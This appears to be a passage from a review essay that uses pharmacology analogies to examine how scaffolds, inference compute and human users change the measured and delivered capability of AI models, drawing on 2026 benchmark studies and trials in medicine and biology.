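If capability always depends on which aids are permitted, evaluators might as well test the deployed configuration rather than the base model, as Lin recommends. In one of his examples, adding retrieval improved GPT-4's accuracy on a test of up-to-date knowledge by 32.6–49.0%, with no change to the model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after testing 66 combinations of model and harness. Both the ranking of the models and the best harness for each depended on the kind of task. However, each task was run only once, and tools and budgets were not fully matched, so chance or these mismatches may explain some of the changes.

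The operational model helps show why such changes in ranking are a problem for the idea of intrinsic capability. Extra receptors multiply every drug's τ by the same factor. In the example, the stronger drug's τ is twice the weaker drug's in both tissues, so the ratio doesn't depend on the number of receptors. If scaffolds worked like this, an evaluator could give each model a single number for its relative strength that held in every scaffold. Changing the scaffold could make the gap between two models' scores too small to detect, but it couldn't put the weaker model ahead.

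*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found that changing the harness reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found reversals within a single benchmark. Reversals between closely matched models can happen by chance, but if any of these are real, no single number per model can rank the models correctly in every harness.

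Defenders of intrinsic capability can reply that some of what a model can do clearly carries over when its weights move to a new setup. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of published results, reports that newer Claude models raised scores by about 24 percentage points in each of two software-engineering scaffolds, from 49.0% to 73.2% in one and from 52.8% to 76.8% in the other. The two scaffolds ran different pairs of models, so the close match between the gains is partly luck, but crediting both gains to the scaffolds would still be implausible.

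The view that only the deployed configuration counts also gives little guidance about untested configurations. A company that puts a new model into its existing product expects some of the model's earlier results to carry over. If none did, the company would have no reason to choose one model over another. How much carries over may depend on the measure. In *When Agents Fail*, one DeepSeek model's average rate of valid completion, which is separate from task success, stayed between 91.30% and 93.98% on four benchmarks across four harnesses.

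Both views allow judging a finished product as a whole. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* accepts that harness improvements are real gains, and objects only to ranking models by score without knowing which harness produced each score.

### Supplying the earlier steps

More recently, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate an intrinsic capability by experiment. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, they tested models that handle images and video as well as text. A model asked to put scenes from several cameras in order may fail because it can't reason about time, or because it misjudged where a camera was. To distinguish these causes, the researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, split ten tasks into 46 smaller ones and recorded which steps depended on which.

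They then measured each model's success rate at each step under three conditions. Natural capability is the rate without help, intrinsic capability is the rate when the prompt contains correct answers to the earlier steps, and resilience capability is the rate when the prompt contains wrong ones. The table gives averages for 12 models.

| Type of step | Natural capability | Intrinsic capability |
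|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 |

An evaluator would conclude from the natural scores that the models were worst at cognition, meaning high-level reasoning. When the models were given correct answers to the earlier steps, 54% of their errors on cognitive steps disappeared, and cognition moved from last place to second. Most spatial and temporal errors remained, so those skills probably need more work. Supplying only the most useful earlier answer produced 84% of the total gain, and that answer was rarely the one that was hardest for the models to work out.

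This method is the closest thing in AI evaluation to injecting a drug into a vein, because it bypasses the steps where earlier mistakes would build up. But it bypasses only the steps the researchers listed. If they had divided a task differently, the same weights could have had a different intrinsic capability.

The supplied answers also do more than remove earlier mistakes. On cognitive steps, 10 of the 12 models did better with wrong answers than with none, perhaps because even a wrong answer indicates which steps to think about. Some of the gain from correct answers may have the same cause. The correct answers also came with image markings where relevant, while the wrong ones were only text.

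The four best models had almost the same intrinsic capability (0.88–0.91 on perception, for example), though their natural scores differed more. Hu and colleagues infer that these models differ mainly in their mistakes on earlier steps. That may be right, but generous help can also make unequal models look alike, just as spare receptors can make unequal drugs look alike. Repeating the test with harder final steps would help show which explanation is correct.

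### A profile or a lower bound

Every score comes from some setup, so an intrinsic capability can't be a score free of any setup. An evaluator can instead defend a lower bound. If a model reliably succeeds in a permitted setup, and not by recalling memorised answers, its weights can do at least that much with that help. A better scaffold may later raise the bound, but failure in a worse one doesn't lower it. In the invented hospital example, the 62 and the 85 are both lower bounds for the same weights, measured with different aids.

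Comparing models usually requires a profile, which is a set of results across several stated setups. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions. Under this definition, one wrong answer needs explaining but does not prove that the model lacks an ability. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) stores each measurement with the model, dataset version and configuration that produced it, and its profiles leave unmeasured items blank.

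A profile can also show that which model does better depends on the budget. Burgueño and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two drugs, one that binds very tightly but can reach only 50% of the maximum response, and another that binds less tightly but can reach 83%. Their figures imply that the tight-binding drug has the larger effect below about 710 nanomolar and the other drug does above it. Two AI models could likewise switch rank as their token limits rise, and a single score for each would not show this.

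Open Education Alberta explains that drug developers often test a new drug in a different tissue from the one it is meant to treat, so the response may be misleadingly weak. They therefore compare it with an established drug known to work well in patients. If the established drug also produces a weak response in the test tissue, and the new drug's response is close to it, the new drug should work nearly as well in patients.

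An evaluator could similarly test a new model alongside one whose performance in the product is already known. The comparison would be more trustworthy if the same model scored higher in each of several scaffolds, since a reversal would mean that the laboratory result might not hold in the product.

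## How much do compute, scaffolding and tools change a score?

An evaluator can measure the effect of a setup by running the same model repeatedly and changing one part at a time. Several researchers did this in 2026, without human users. They found that compute and scaffolds can change a score by from a fraction of a point to nearly 30 points, depending heavily on the model and the test.

### Compute as a dose

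*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures the effect of inference compute using 12 models and seven benchmarks. Inference compute is the obvious dose in the task reading. The main experiment ran six models on five benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. For the other two benchmarks, which test hacking skills, the researchers reused the institute's earlier results, which had limits of 50 and 100 million tokens.

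In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at every task. In half of them, the software reported whether each submitted answer was right, while in the rest it only acknowledged the answer. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but an attempt ended early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

The researchers plot the results as a cumulative success curve. For tasks that are simply right or wrong, its height at t tokens is:

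S(t) = attempts with a correct answer within t tokens / all attempts

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem. Three reach the right answer, after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens, and the other two never do. An evaluator would report a success rate of 20% with a limit of one million tokens per attempt, 40% with two million and 60% with ten million.

This curve cannot fall, because a correct answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The curves therefore show what a model can find, which may be more than a user would receive.

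The next table shows the average gain in score from raising the token limit above what evaluators usually allow. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in the limit, assuming that each tenfold increase raises the score by the same amount.

| Benchmark | Usual upper limit | Limit in the experiment | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
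| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (jobs on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The raw gains on the last three benchmarks were all small, but the increases in compute behind them differed widely. TerminalBench gained 1.3 points from a limit only 37% higher, while HealthBench gained almost nothing from 625 times as many tokens. All these averages are rough. The FrontierMath gain varied between models by about as much as the average gain, and the test had only 12 problems, so each was worth more than 8 points.

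### What a flat curve can mean

When a drug's effect stops rising with the dose, a pharmacologist may conclude that it has reached its maximum. The same conclusion would be premature for HealthBench. Without feedback, every HealthBench attempt ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and none ran out of tokens, so raising the token limit didn't make the models use more of them.

Splitting the same compute across several attempts did help. The researchers compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total compute, counting an answer as a success if it scored above the middle of the range. The chance of at least one success rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, where an answer had to be correct. On SWE-Bench Pro it rose by less than 3 points. Someone would still have to pick the good answer out of ten, so a user might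 not see the whole gain.

Feedback also affects scores on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. An evaluator who gives this feedback is adding information as well as compute. In real use, a programmer's tests can provide it, but a person asking an expert question usually can't.

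A curve can also be flat because the model is too weak for extra compute to help. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the curves levelled off for both the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability at a low score, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

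Small token budgets can understate how much newer models have improved. In an invented example, an older model solves 40% of a benchmark with one million tokens and 42% with ten million, while its successor solves 42% and 65%. A test that stopped at one million tokens would show an improvement of 2 points, instead of the 23 points at ten million. The real FrontierMath curves were somewhat similar, in that the two oldest models generally levelled off earlier than their successors.

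The researchers also checked where the progress between generations came from. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and solved them more reliably on five, but needed fewer tokens per solved task on only four. In Emax terms, newer models raised the maximum more consistently than they lowered the EC50, and a higher maximum is hard to detect at a small dose.

### Changing the scaffold

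Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Each model tried every question three times in each scaffold. Starace published the predictions and the planned analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

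In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools until it has an answer. In the second, the same model serves as a planner, an actor that uses the tools, and a rater that can send the answer back. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 86 harder (Level 2) questions. It leaves out runs that hit a particular software fault. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures. The last column compares only the second and third scaffolds, which had the same tools.

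| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Largest gap | Gap with equal tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

The largest gap is 28 points, for Opus, but this excludes runs affected by a software error. Anthropic's service had begun returning an error code that its own software library couldn't read. The error affected 43 of Opus's 258 runs with the planner, actor and rater, and none of its ReAct runs. If the affected runs count as wrong answers, the gap shrinks to 14 points. Excluding them is a fairer test of the scaffold, though it may overstate the scaffold's benefit if the error occurred mostly on difficult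 questions.

The unequal tools are a more serious problem. ReAct had a full web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The 28 points therefore reflect both the scaffold's structure and its tools. Opus's scores differed by only about 1 point between the two scaffolds with equal tools.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, which would fit Epoch AI's finding that scaffolds matter most for weaker ones. The study's most surprising result was that Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, had the largest gap on the harder questions. But with equal tools, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, as Starace had predicted. The surprising result may therefore be due more to the tools in the ReAct scaffold than to the strength of the model.

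Even with equal tools, the best scaffold depended on the model. Switching from the planner, actor and rater scaffold to the plan-then-execute scaffold lowered Haiku's score by 26 points and raised Gemini's by 11. Both changes were too large to be due to chance.

Starace's formal test for such an interaction compares two statistical models. In the first, each scaffold shifts every AI model's log-odds of success by the same amount, where the odds are right answers divided by wrong ones. In the second, the shift can differ between AI models, and this fitted far better (p < 0.0001), whether or not the faulty runs were included.

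The operational model of drug action would also predict the first statistical model if scaffolds worked like extra receptors. A drug's largest effect is τ / (1 + τ), which corresponds to odds of τ, so multiplying every drug's τ by the same factor adds the same amount to every drug's log-odds. Starace's result is evidence that scaffolds don't behave this way, although the test included the ReAct runs, which used different tools. The interaction is too large for a single number to describe what a scaffold contributes.

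On the harder questions, ReAct's runs averaged 4,800 output tokens and 22 tool calls, against 2,900 tokens and about six calls for the plan-then-execute scaffold, so low compute does not explain ReAct's poor scores. ReAct reached a correct answer in 38% of runs in which a tool returned an error, compared with 57% for the planner, actor and rater.

To control costs, Starace ran all the models with their reasoning modes off, although the original plan was to leave them on. A model that reasons at length before acting may already do much of what a planner does, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

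*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a smaller comparison on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. It tested three models in four scaffolds each, and changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 27 points. All three models scored lowest with ReAct. But each combination of model and scaffold had only one attempt at each of 15 tasks. A gap of 27 points is therefore a difference of four tasks, and chance alone could account for about two of them.

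### Which parts of a scaffold help?

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines, yet its reported scores on a software-repair benchmark are in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times larger. The comparison is loose because the reports used different models, but it suggests that much of the code in a large scaffold serves purposes other than raising the score, such as safety, cost control and recovery from errors.

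Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, tested the parts of a harness separately. They began with a bare harness whose only tool ran commands on a computer, and had AI agents improve it over ten rounds. The model was GPT-5.4 throughout. They then put each improved part into the original harness on its own and ran the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.

| Harness | Tasks solved | Change in points |
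|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | |
| With the new memory only | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| With the new tools only | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| With the new middleware only | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| With the new system prompt only | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| With all four | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The memory held 12 lessons about cases that are easy to get wrong. The new tools included a much larger program for running commands, which showed the model hints from nearby files. The middleware, code that runs between the model's steps, forced a final check before the model could finish. The system prompt contained 79 lines of general advice, which lowered the score when used without the other parts.

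The gains from the three helpful parts add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the parts interact. The overall scores are weak evidence for this, because the sum leaves out the prompt, which lowered the score. Including it brings the total to 8.8 points, and the remaining difference of 1.5 points is equivalent to little more than one task. The 55 tasks of medium difficulty give better evidence, since the separate changes add up to 18 points there and the full harness gained only 10. Lin and colleagues suggest that the memory, middleware and prompt all make the model check its work, so combining them wastes steps on repeated checks.

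Some of the gain may also come from fitting the harness to the test. Lin and colleagues measured the result on the same 89 tasks that the AI agents had used to improve the harness, and they reported the best version from the ten rounds. On SWE-bench Verified, which the agents had not used, the new harness raised the score only from 75.2% to 75.6%, though it used 12% fewer tokens. In the drug analogy, lessons learned from a benchmark's own tasks are closer to an active ingredient than to a better way of delivering the drug.

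The harness did help other models on the original tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 10.1 points, Qwen 3.6 Plus 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.1, and their ranking stayed the same. GPT-5.4 gained 7.3 points at the reasoning setting used to develop the harness, but only 2.3 at the settings above and below it. Lin and colleagues had fitted the time limit to the development setting, and more attempts ran out of time at the higher one.

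### Do models keep their rank?

If every model's score moved up or down together, an evaluator could still trust the ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, finds that rankings are easier to predict than scores when a new scaffold appears. That appears to offer some reassurance about rankings.

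Ndzomga set aside the results from one scaffold, used the others to choose a smaller set of tasks, and checked how well results on those tasks predicted results on the full benchmark. With the best method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 means identical order. About 90% of pairs were in the right order. The predicted scores explained only 65% of the variation in actual scores.

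This shows that a benchmark can be shortened without greatly changing its ranking, but not that models would keep their order with a different scaffold. Ndzomga ranked combinations of model and scaffold, and each combination used the same scaffold on the short and full benchmarks.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* addresses the question more directly, with 30,859 attempts from 22 benchmarks. It estimates how closely two scaffolds would agree on the order of the same models. With a large number of tasks, this inter-scaffold reliability approaches:

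reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_interaction)

V_model measures how much the models' average scores across scaffolds differ. V_interaction measures how much of a model's advantage depends on the scaffold. If every scaffold helped all models equally, V_interaction would be 0 and the reliability would be 1. If V_model and V_interaction were equal, the reliability would be 0.5.

The estimates ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another, so a change of scaffold would largely preserve some rankings of models but not others. Rankings of fixed combinations were much more stable, with reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994. Ndzomga's stable rankings were also of fixed combinations, which resolves most of the apparent conflict with these results.

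Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.097, because each benchmark covers so few scaffolds. Averaging over several scaffolds works better because it divides V_interaction by the number of scaffolds. If V_model and V_interaction are equal, going from one scaffold to five raises the limit on reliability from 0.50 to 0.83. But testing more scaffolds is expensive. By Ndzomga's figures, running a typical agent on the main collection of benchmarks costs roughly $800. Most of these benchmarks include only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates of inter-scaffold reliability are also imprecise.

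Starace's results show that a fairly stable ranking may still not be stable enough to pick a winner. With the faulty runs left out, GPT-5.5 came first in ReAct, Opus with the planner, actor and rater, and Gemini in the plan-then-execute scaffold. Sonnet was fourth and Haiku fifth every time, so the rank correlation between any two scaffolds was 0.70. An evaluator using any of the three could safely have ruled out Haiku, but the choice of winner would have depended on the scaffold. Counting the faulty runs as wrong would put GPT-5.5 first in two scaffolds and Gemini first in the third.

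Scores on safety tests may depend less on the scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models in four deployment setups. According to Starace's summary, the scaffold had little effect on measured safety when the evaluation format stayed the same. A scaffold may change the format, for example by turning a multiple-choice question into an open one, and the effect of the new wording could then be mistaken for an effect of the scaffold. The result is plausible for tests of propensity (what a model tends to do), because a trained habit of refusing is in the weights, which stay the same when the scaffold changes. The result doesn't show that scaffolds have little effect on what a model can do.

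### Old models and missing settings

A more basic problem with published evaluations is that the model was often out of date when researchers tested it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, to measure how far each model was behind the best one then available.

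The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. In an earlier version of the audit, with 4,766 papers, it was 10.85. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave a testing date, so most of the dates in the audit are estimates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Papers that give dates may also be more carefully done in other ways, so the true figure for the rest could well be higher.

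Many papers also omit the settings a reader needs to interpret the score. Only 21.2% of the full articles on reasoning models reported whether the reasoning mode was on. The AI Security Institute's researchers checked 61 published sources for the benchmarks in their compute study and found that 42 gave no token limit.

The experiments on compute and scaffolds are also dated. The newest models in the main compute experiment were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and Starace used their successors, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Developers have since released newer models. The measured gains may not carry over to them, because a model that solves nearly every task with one million tokens has little to gain from ten million.

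Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how the effects of an old model and a poor setup might compound. They assign each shortcoming a fraction of performance retained, such as 0.53 for a weaker scaffold and 0.69 for missing tools, and multiply the fractions. The result is about 12% of what the best available system could do. They acknowledge that some of the fractions also include a change of model, and that multiplying them treats the shortcomings as independent. Starace's results cast doubt on that assumption, because the same change of scaffold lowered Haiku's score and raised Gemini's.

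## How much of a model's ability reaches the person using it?

The experiments on compute and scaffolds had no human users, so they measured delivery only up to the model's final answer. Other researchers have given models to people and scored what the people did, with widely varying results. In one trial, medical students with a model were more than twice as likely to name the right disease. In another, members of the public did worse with a chatbot than without one.

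### What happened to the right answers?

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios each, such as a student whose severe headache starts suddenly at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the relevant conditions and the right action for each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

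The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. With users, the models mentioned one in about 69% of conversations. Fewer than 34.5% of the users' final answers contained one. Dividing each rate by the one before it gives a chain of losses:

from model to conversation: 68.6 / 94.9 = 0.72

from conversation to final answer: 34.5 / 68.6 = 0.50

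overall: 0.72 × 0.50 = 0.36

At most 36% of the models' success on their own therefore survived to the users' answers.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One seems to have held back details on purpose to test the model.

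The models caused some of the early loss. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes a message that drew the advice to lie down. The message mentions a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, so the user had given clear signs of the problem. The 0.72 therefore reflects both what users left out and how unreliably the models handled ordinary descriptions.

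The later loss came when users chose among the suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than the 34% or so they would have got by picking at random from the suggestions.

If the AI's output is the drug and the user is the body, the 0.50 combines absorption with effect. A user may have overlooked the right condition, or read it and preferred another. Asking users afterwards which conditions the chatbot had mentioned would help separate absorption from effect, as a blood sample does for a drug.

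The 0.50 is also probably too high, because it counts answers that users already knew as coming from the chatbots. If a fifth of the users whose chatbot never mentioned a relevant condition named one anyway, they would account for about 6 of the 34.5 percentage points. Only 41% of the correct suggestions would then have reached a final answer.

The losses differed between models. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals.

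| Chatbot | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one to the user | Relevant conditions per final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| None (control group) | | | 0.55–0.67 |

Llama 3 did best when tested alone, but its users did no better than GPT-4o's. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, yet its users identified the fewest. The differences in the middle column could be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of about 6 points, but the table gives no evidence that a model's score when tested alone predicts which chatbot will help people most.

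Bean and colleagues also tried two ways to predict the users' results without human participants. The first was to test the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions, but models sometimes scored above 80% on these when their users scored below 20% on the scenarios. The second was to have another language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios. For now, measuring this kind of loss seems to require human participants.

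The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group. The chatbots made people worse at naming conditions but not measurably worse at deciding what to do, which matters more to a patient. Participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully.

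### Worse than no chatbot

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If 34.5% of the chatbot users named one, about 48% of the control group did.

Bioavailability lies between 0 and 1, so it can't describe this result. At 0, the body absorbs none of the drug, and the tablet has no effect on the patient. But an evaluator who treated the gain over the control group as the fraction absorbed would get a negative number here.

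The chain of losses gives 0.36 for the same trial because it leaves out what people can do without a chatbot. People in the control group had search engines and some knowledge of common illnesses, so they were not like patients on a placebo. Chatbot users had the same knowledge but may have relied on it less. Similarly, a patient may get worse if she gives up a fairly effective medicine for a stronger one that she absorbs badly. The new medicine's bioavailability could still be 0.36, and the harm would come from stopping the old one.

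The Emax formula assumes that taking the drug leaves E0, the effect without it, unchanged. That assumption fails if people stop searching or thinking for themselves once they have a chatbot. Bean and colleagues didn't test whether this explains their result. Wrong suggestions may also have contributed to it, since about two-thirds of the conditions the models suggested were incorrect.

A low baseline leaves more room for a model to help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, whose top diagnoses were correct 77.5% of the time with a model and 32.4% without. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. Bean and colleagues used common conditions and warn that results might differ for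 rare ones. But medical students also know which symptoms matter, so the low baseline may explain only part of the gain.

### Chatbots that ask the questions

Doctors ask about symptoms that patients may not know to mention, and a chatbot can do the same. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms to one of five chatbots, assigned at random and all using Google's Gemini models. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. Two worked through the standard questions doctors learn to ask, and two chose their own questions.

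The four chatbots that asked questions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. An answer counted as accurate if the chatbot's five suggestions included the diagnosis a health professional had given the participant. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the chatbots' own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether the chatbot asks for more information seems to matter more than exactly which questions it asks.

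However, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's suggestions, not the users' conclusions, so their result concerns only the loss between model and conversation. The later loss, between conversation and conclusion, also matters. As a rough calculation, if interviewing raised the 0.72 in Bean and colleagues' trial by the same proportion, it would become 0.92. If about half of the correct suggestions were still left out of users' final answers, about 44% of those answers would contain a relevant condition, still below the control group's 48%.

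*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions that guided people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Google offered the study to 5,960 adults through its health app. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to each patient, and about as safe as the ordinary ones. Users of the guided versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. But they answered the survey right after the conversation, so their answers can't show whether their appointments went better.

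No published trial appears to have repeated Bean and colleagues' full comparison using newer models. They collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have released several generations of models since. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit or whether the gap would grow.

### Beginners in biology

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners carry out physical laboratory work. This matters for safety because some laboratory skills could be misused. For eight weeks in mid-2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of tasks. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

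Four of the 77 people with models completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). That difference means very little with so few successes, so Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data fit a modest benefit best, but they don't rule out a small harm or a more than twofold gain.

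Partial progress showed the models' effect more clearly than final completion did, because hardly anyone in either group finished. Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 steps, and on 21 of them the completion rate was higher among model users. A drug with a steep concentration–effect curve can be misleading in a similar way, because raising the concentration near the bottom of the curve barely changes the effect.

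Part of the shortfall came from the models themselves. They gave usable instructions for some tasks, but for one they often got details wrong, so better communication alone would not have fixed the problem. Safety classifiers (programs that block risky requests) can't explain the small gain, because the researchers chose versions of the models without them.

People with models ran fewer internet searches than the control group, a kind of substitution that may have hurt Bean and colleagues' participants. Yet both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

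*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain on computer-based biology tasks, with models from about the same period. Access to models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16. These participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and only had to submit an answer. The study was small, with groups of 10 and 47 people.

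The models alone often did better than people using them, which means that much of the models' ability still didn't reach the answers. Safeguards probably explain little of that loss, since 89.6% of the model users gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. But on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions from the compute experiments, people with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Dividing the first score by the second gives a "bioavailability" of 1.3, which is impossible because bioavailability must be between 0 and 1.

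This result has ordinary explanations. The people could search the web and compare several models, while each model tested alone had no worked examples and no one to check its answers. A few participants also found some of the questions online.

The resources people have besides the model matter in this study too. For one benchmark, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants a key research paper. Participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that was not significant. The researchers suggest that access to the paper removed much of the models' advantage. An accidental omission from the instructions and some model refusals also affected that benchmark, so the result is weak evidence on its own.

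### Doctors and their workflow

The first trials with doctors were disappointing, even though doctors know which details of a case matter and so might be expected to lose less of a model's ability than the public does. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. Access to the model made almost no difference, although the model alone scored far higher than the doctors.

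In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the same cases and scoring system with 70 doctors, but changed how the doctors worked with the model. The doctors pasted the whole case into a customised version of GPT-4. In one workflow, they saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. In the other, they answered first and then received the AI's assessment and a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed.

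| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% |

(Everett and colleagues' abstract gives the score for AI alone as 90%.)

Pasting in the whole case prevents the loss caused by leaving out symptoms. The summary of disagreements makes the later loss less likely because it shows the doctor which points to reconsider. Of the 43 doctors who answered first, 14 typed nothing beyond the required text, and all 14 still changed something in their answers.

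The new workflow is a plausible reason for the larger gain, but the evidence is indirect. No group in Everett and colleagues' trial used an ordinary chatbot, so the comparison depends on different doctors in an earlier trial. The doctors who answered first also looked at each case twice, which might have improved their scores even without AI.

A newer trial shows that a stronger model doesn't remove the problem. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) reports a trial in which 101 doctors wrote management plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but doctors with GPT-5.4 still scored below the leading models working alone.

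Some doctors never used the tool, like patients who don't take their tablets. Those who did averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case, and sending more messages did not predict a better plan. More was lost when doctors left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had included every recommendation, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's own advice, so the doctors evidently knew things that were missing from the model's advice.

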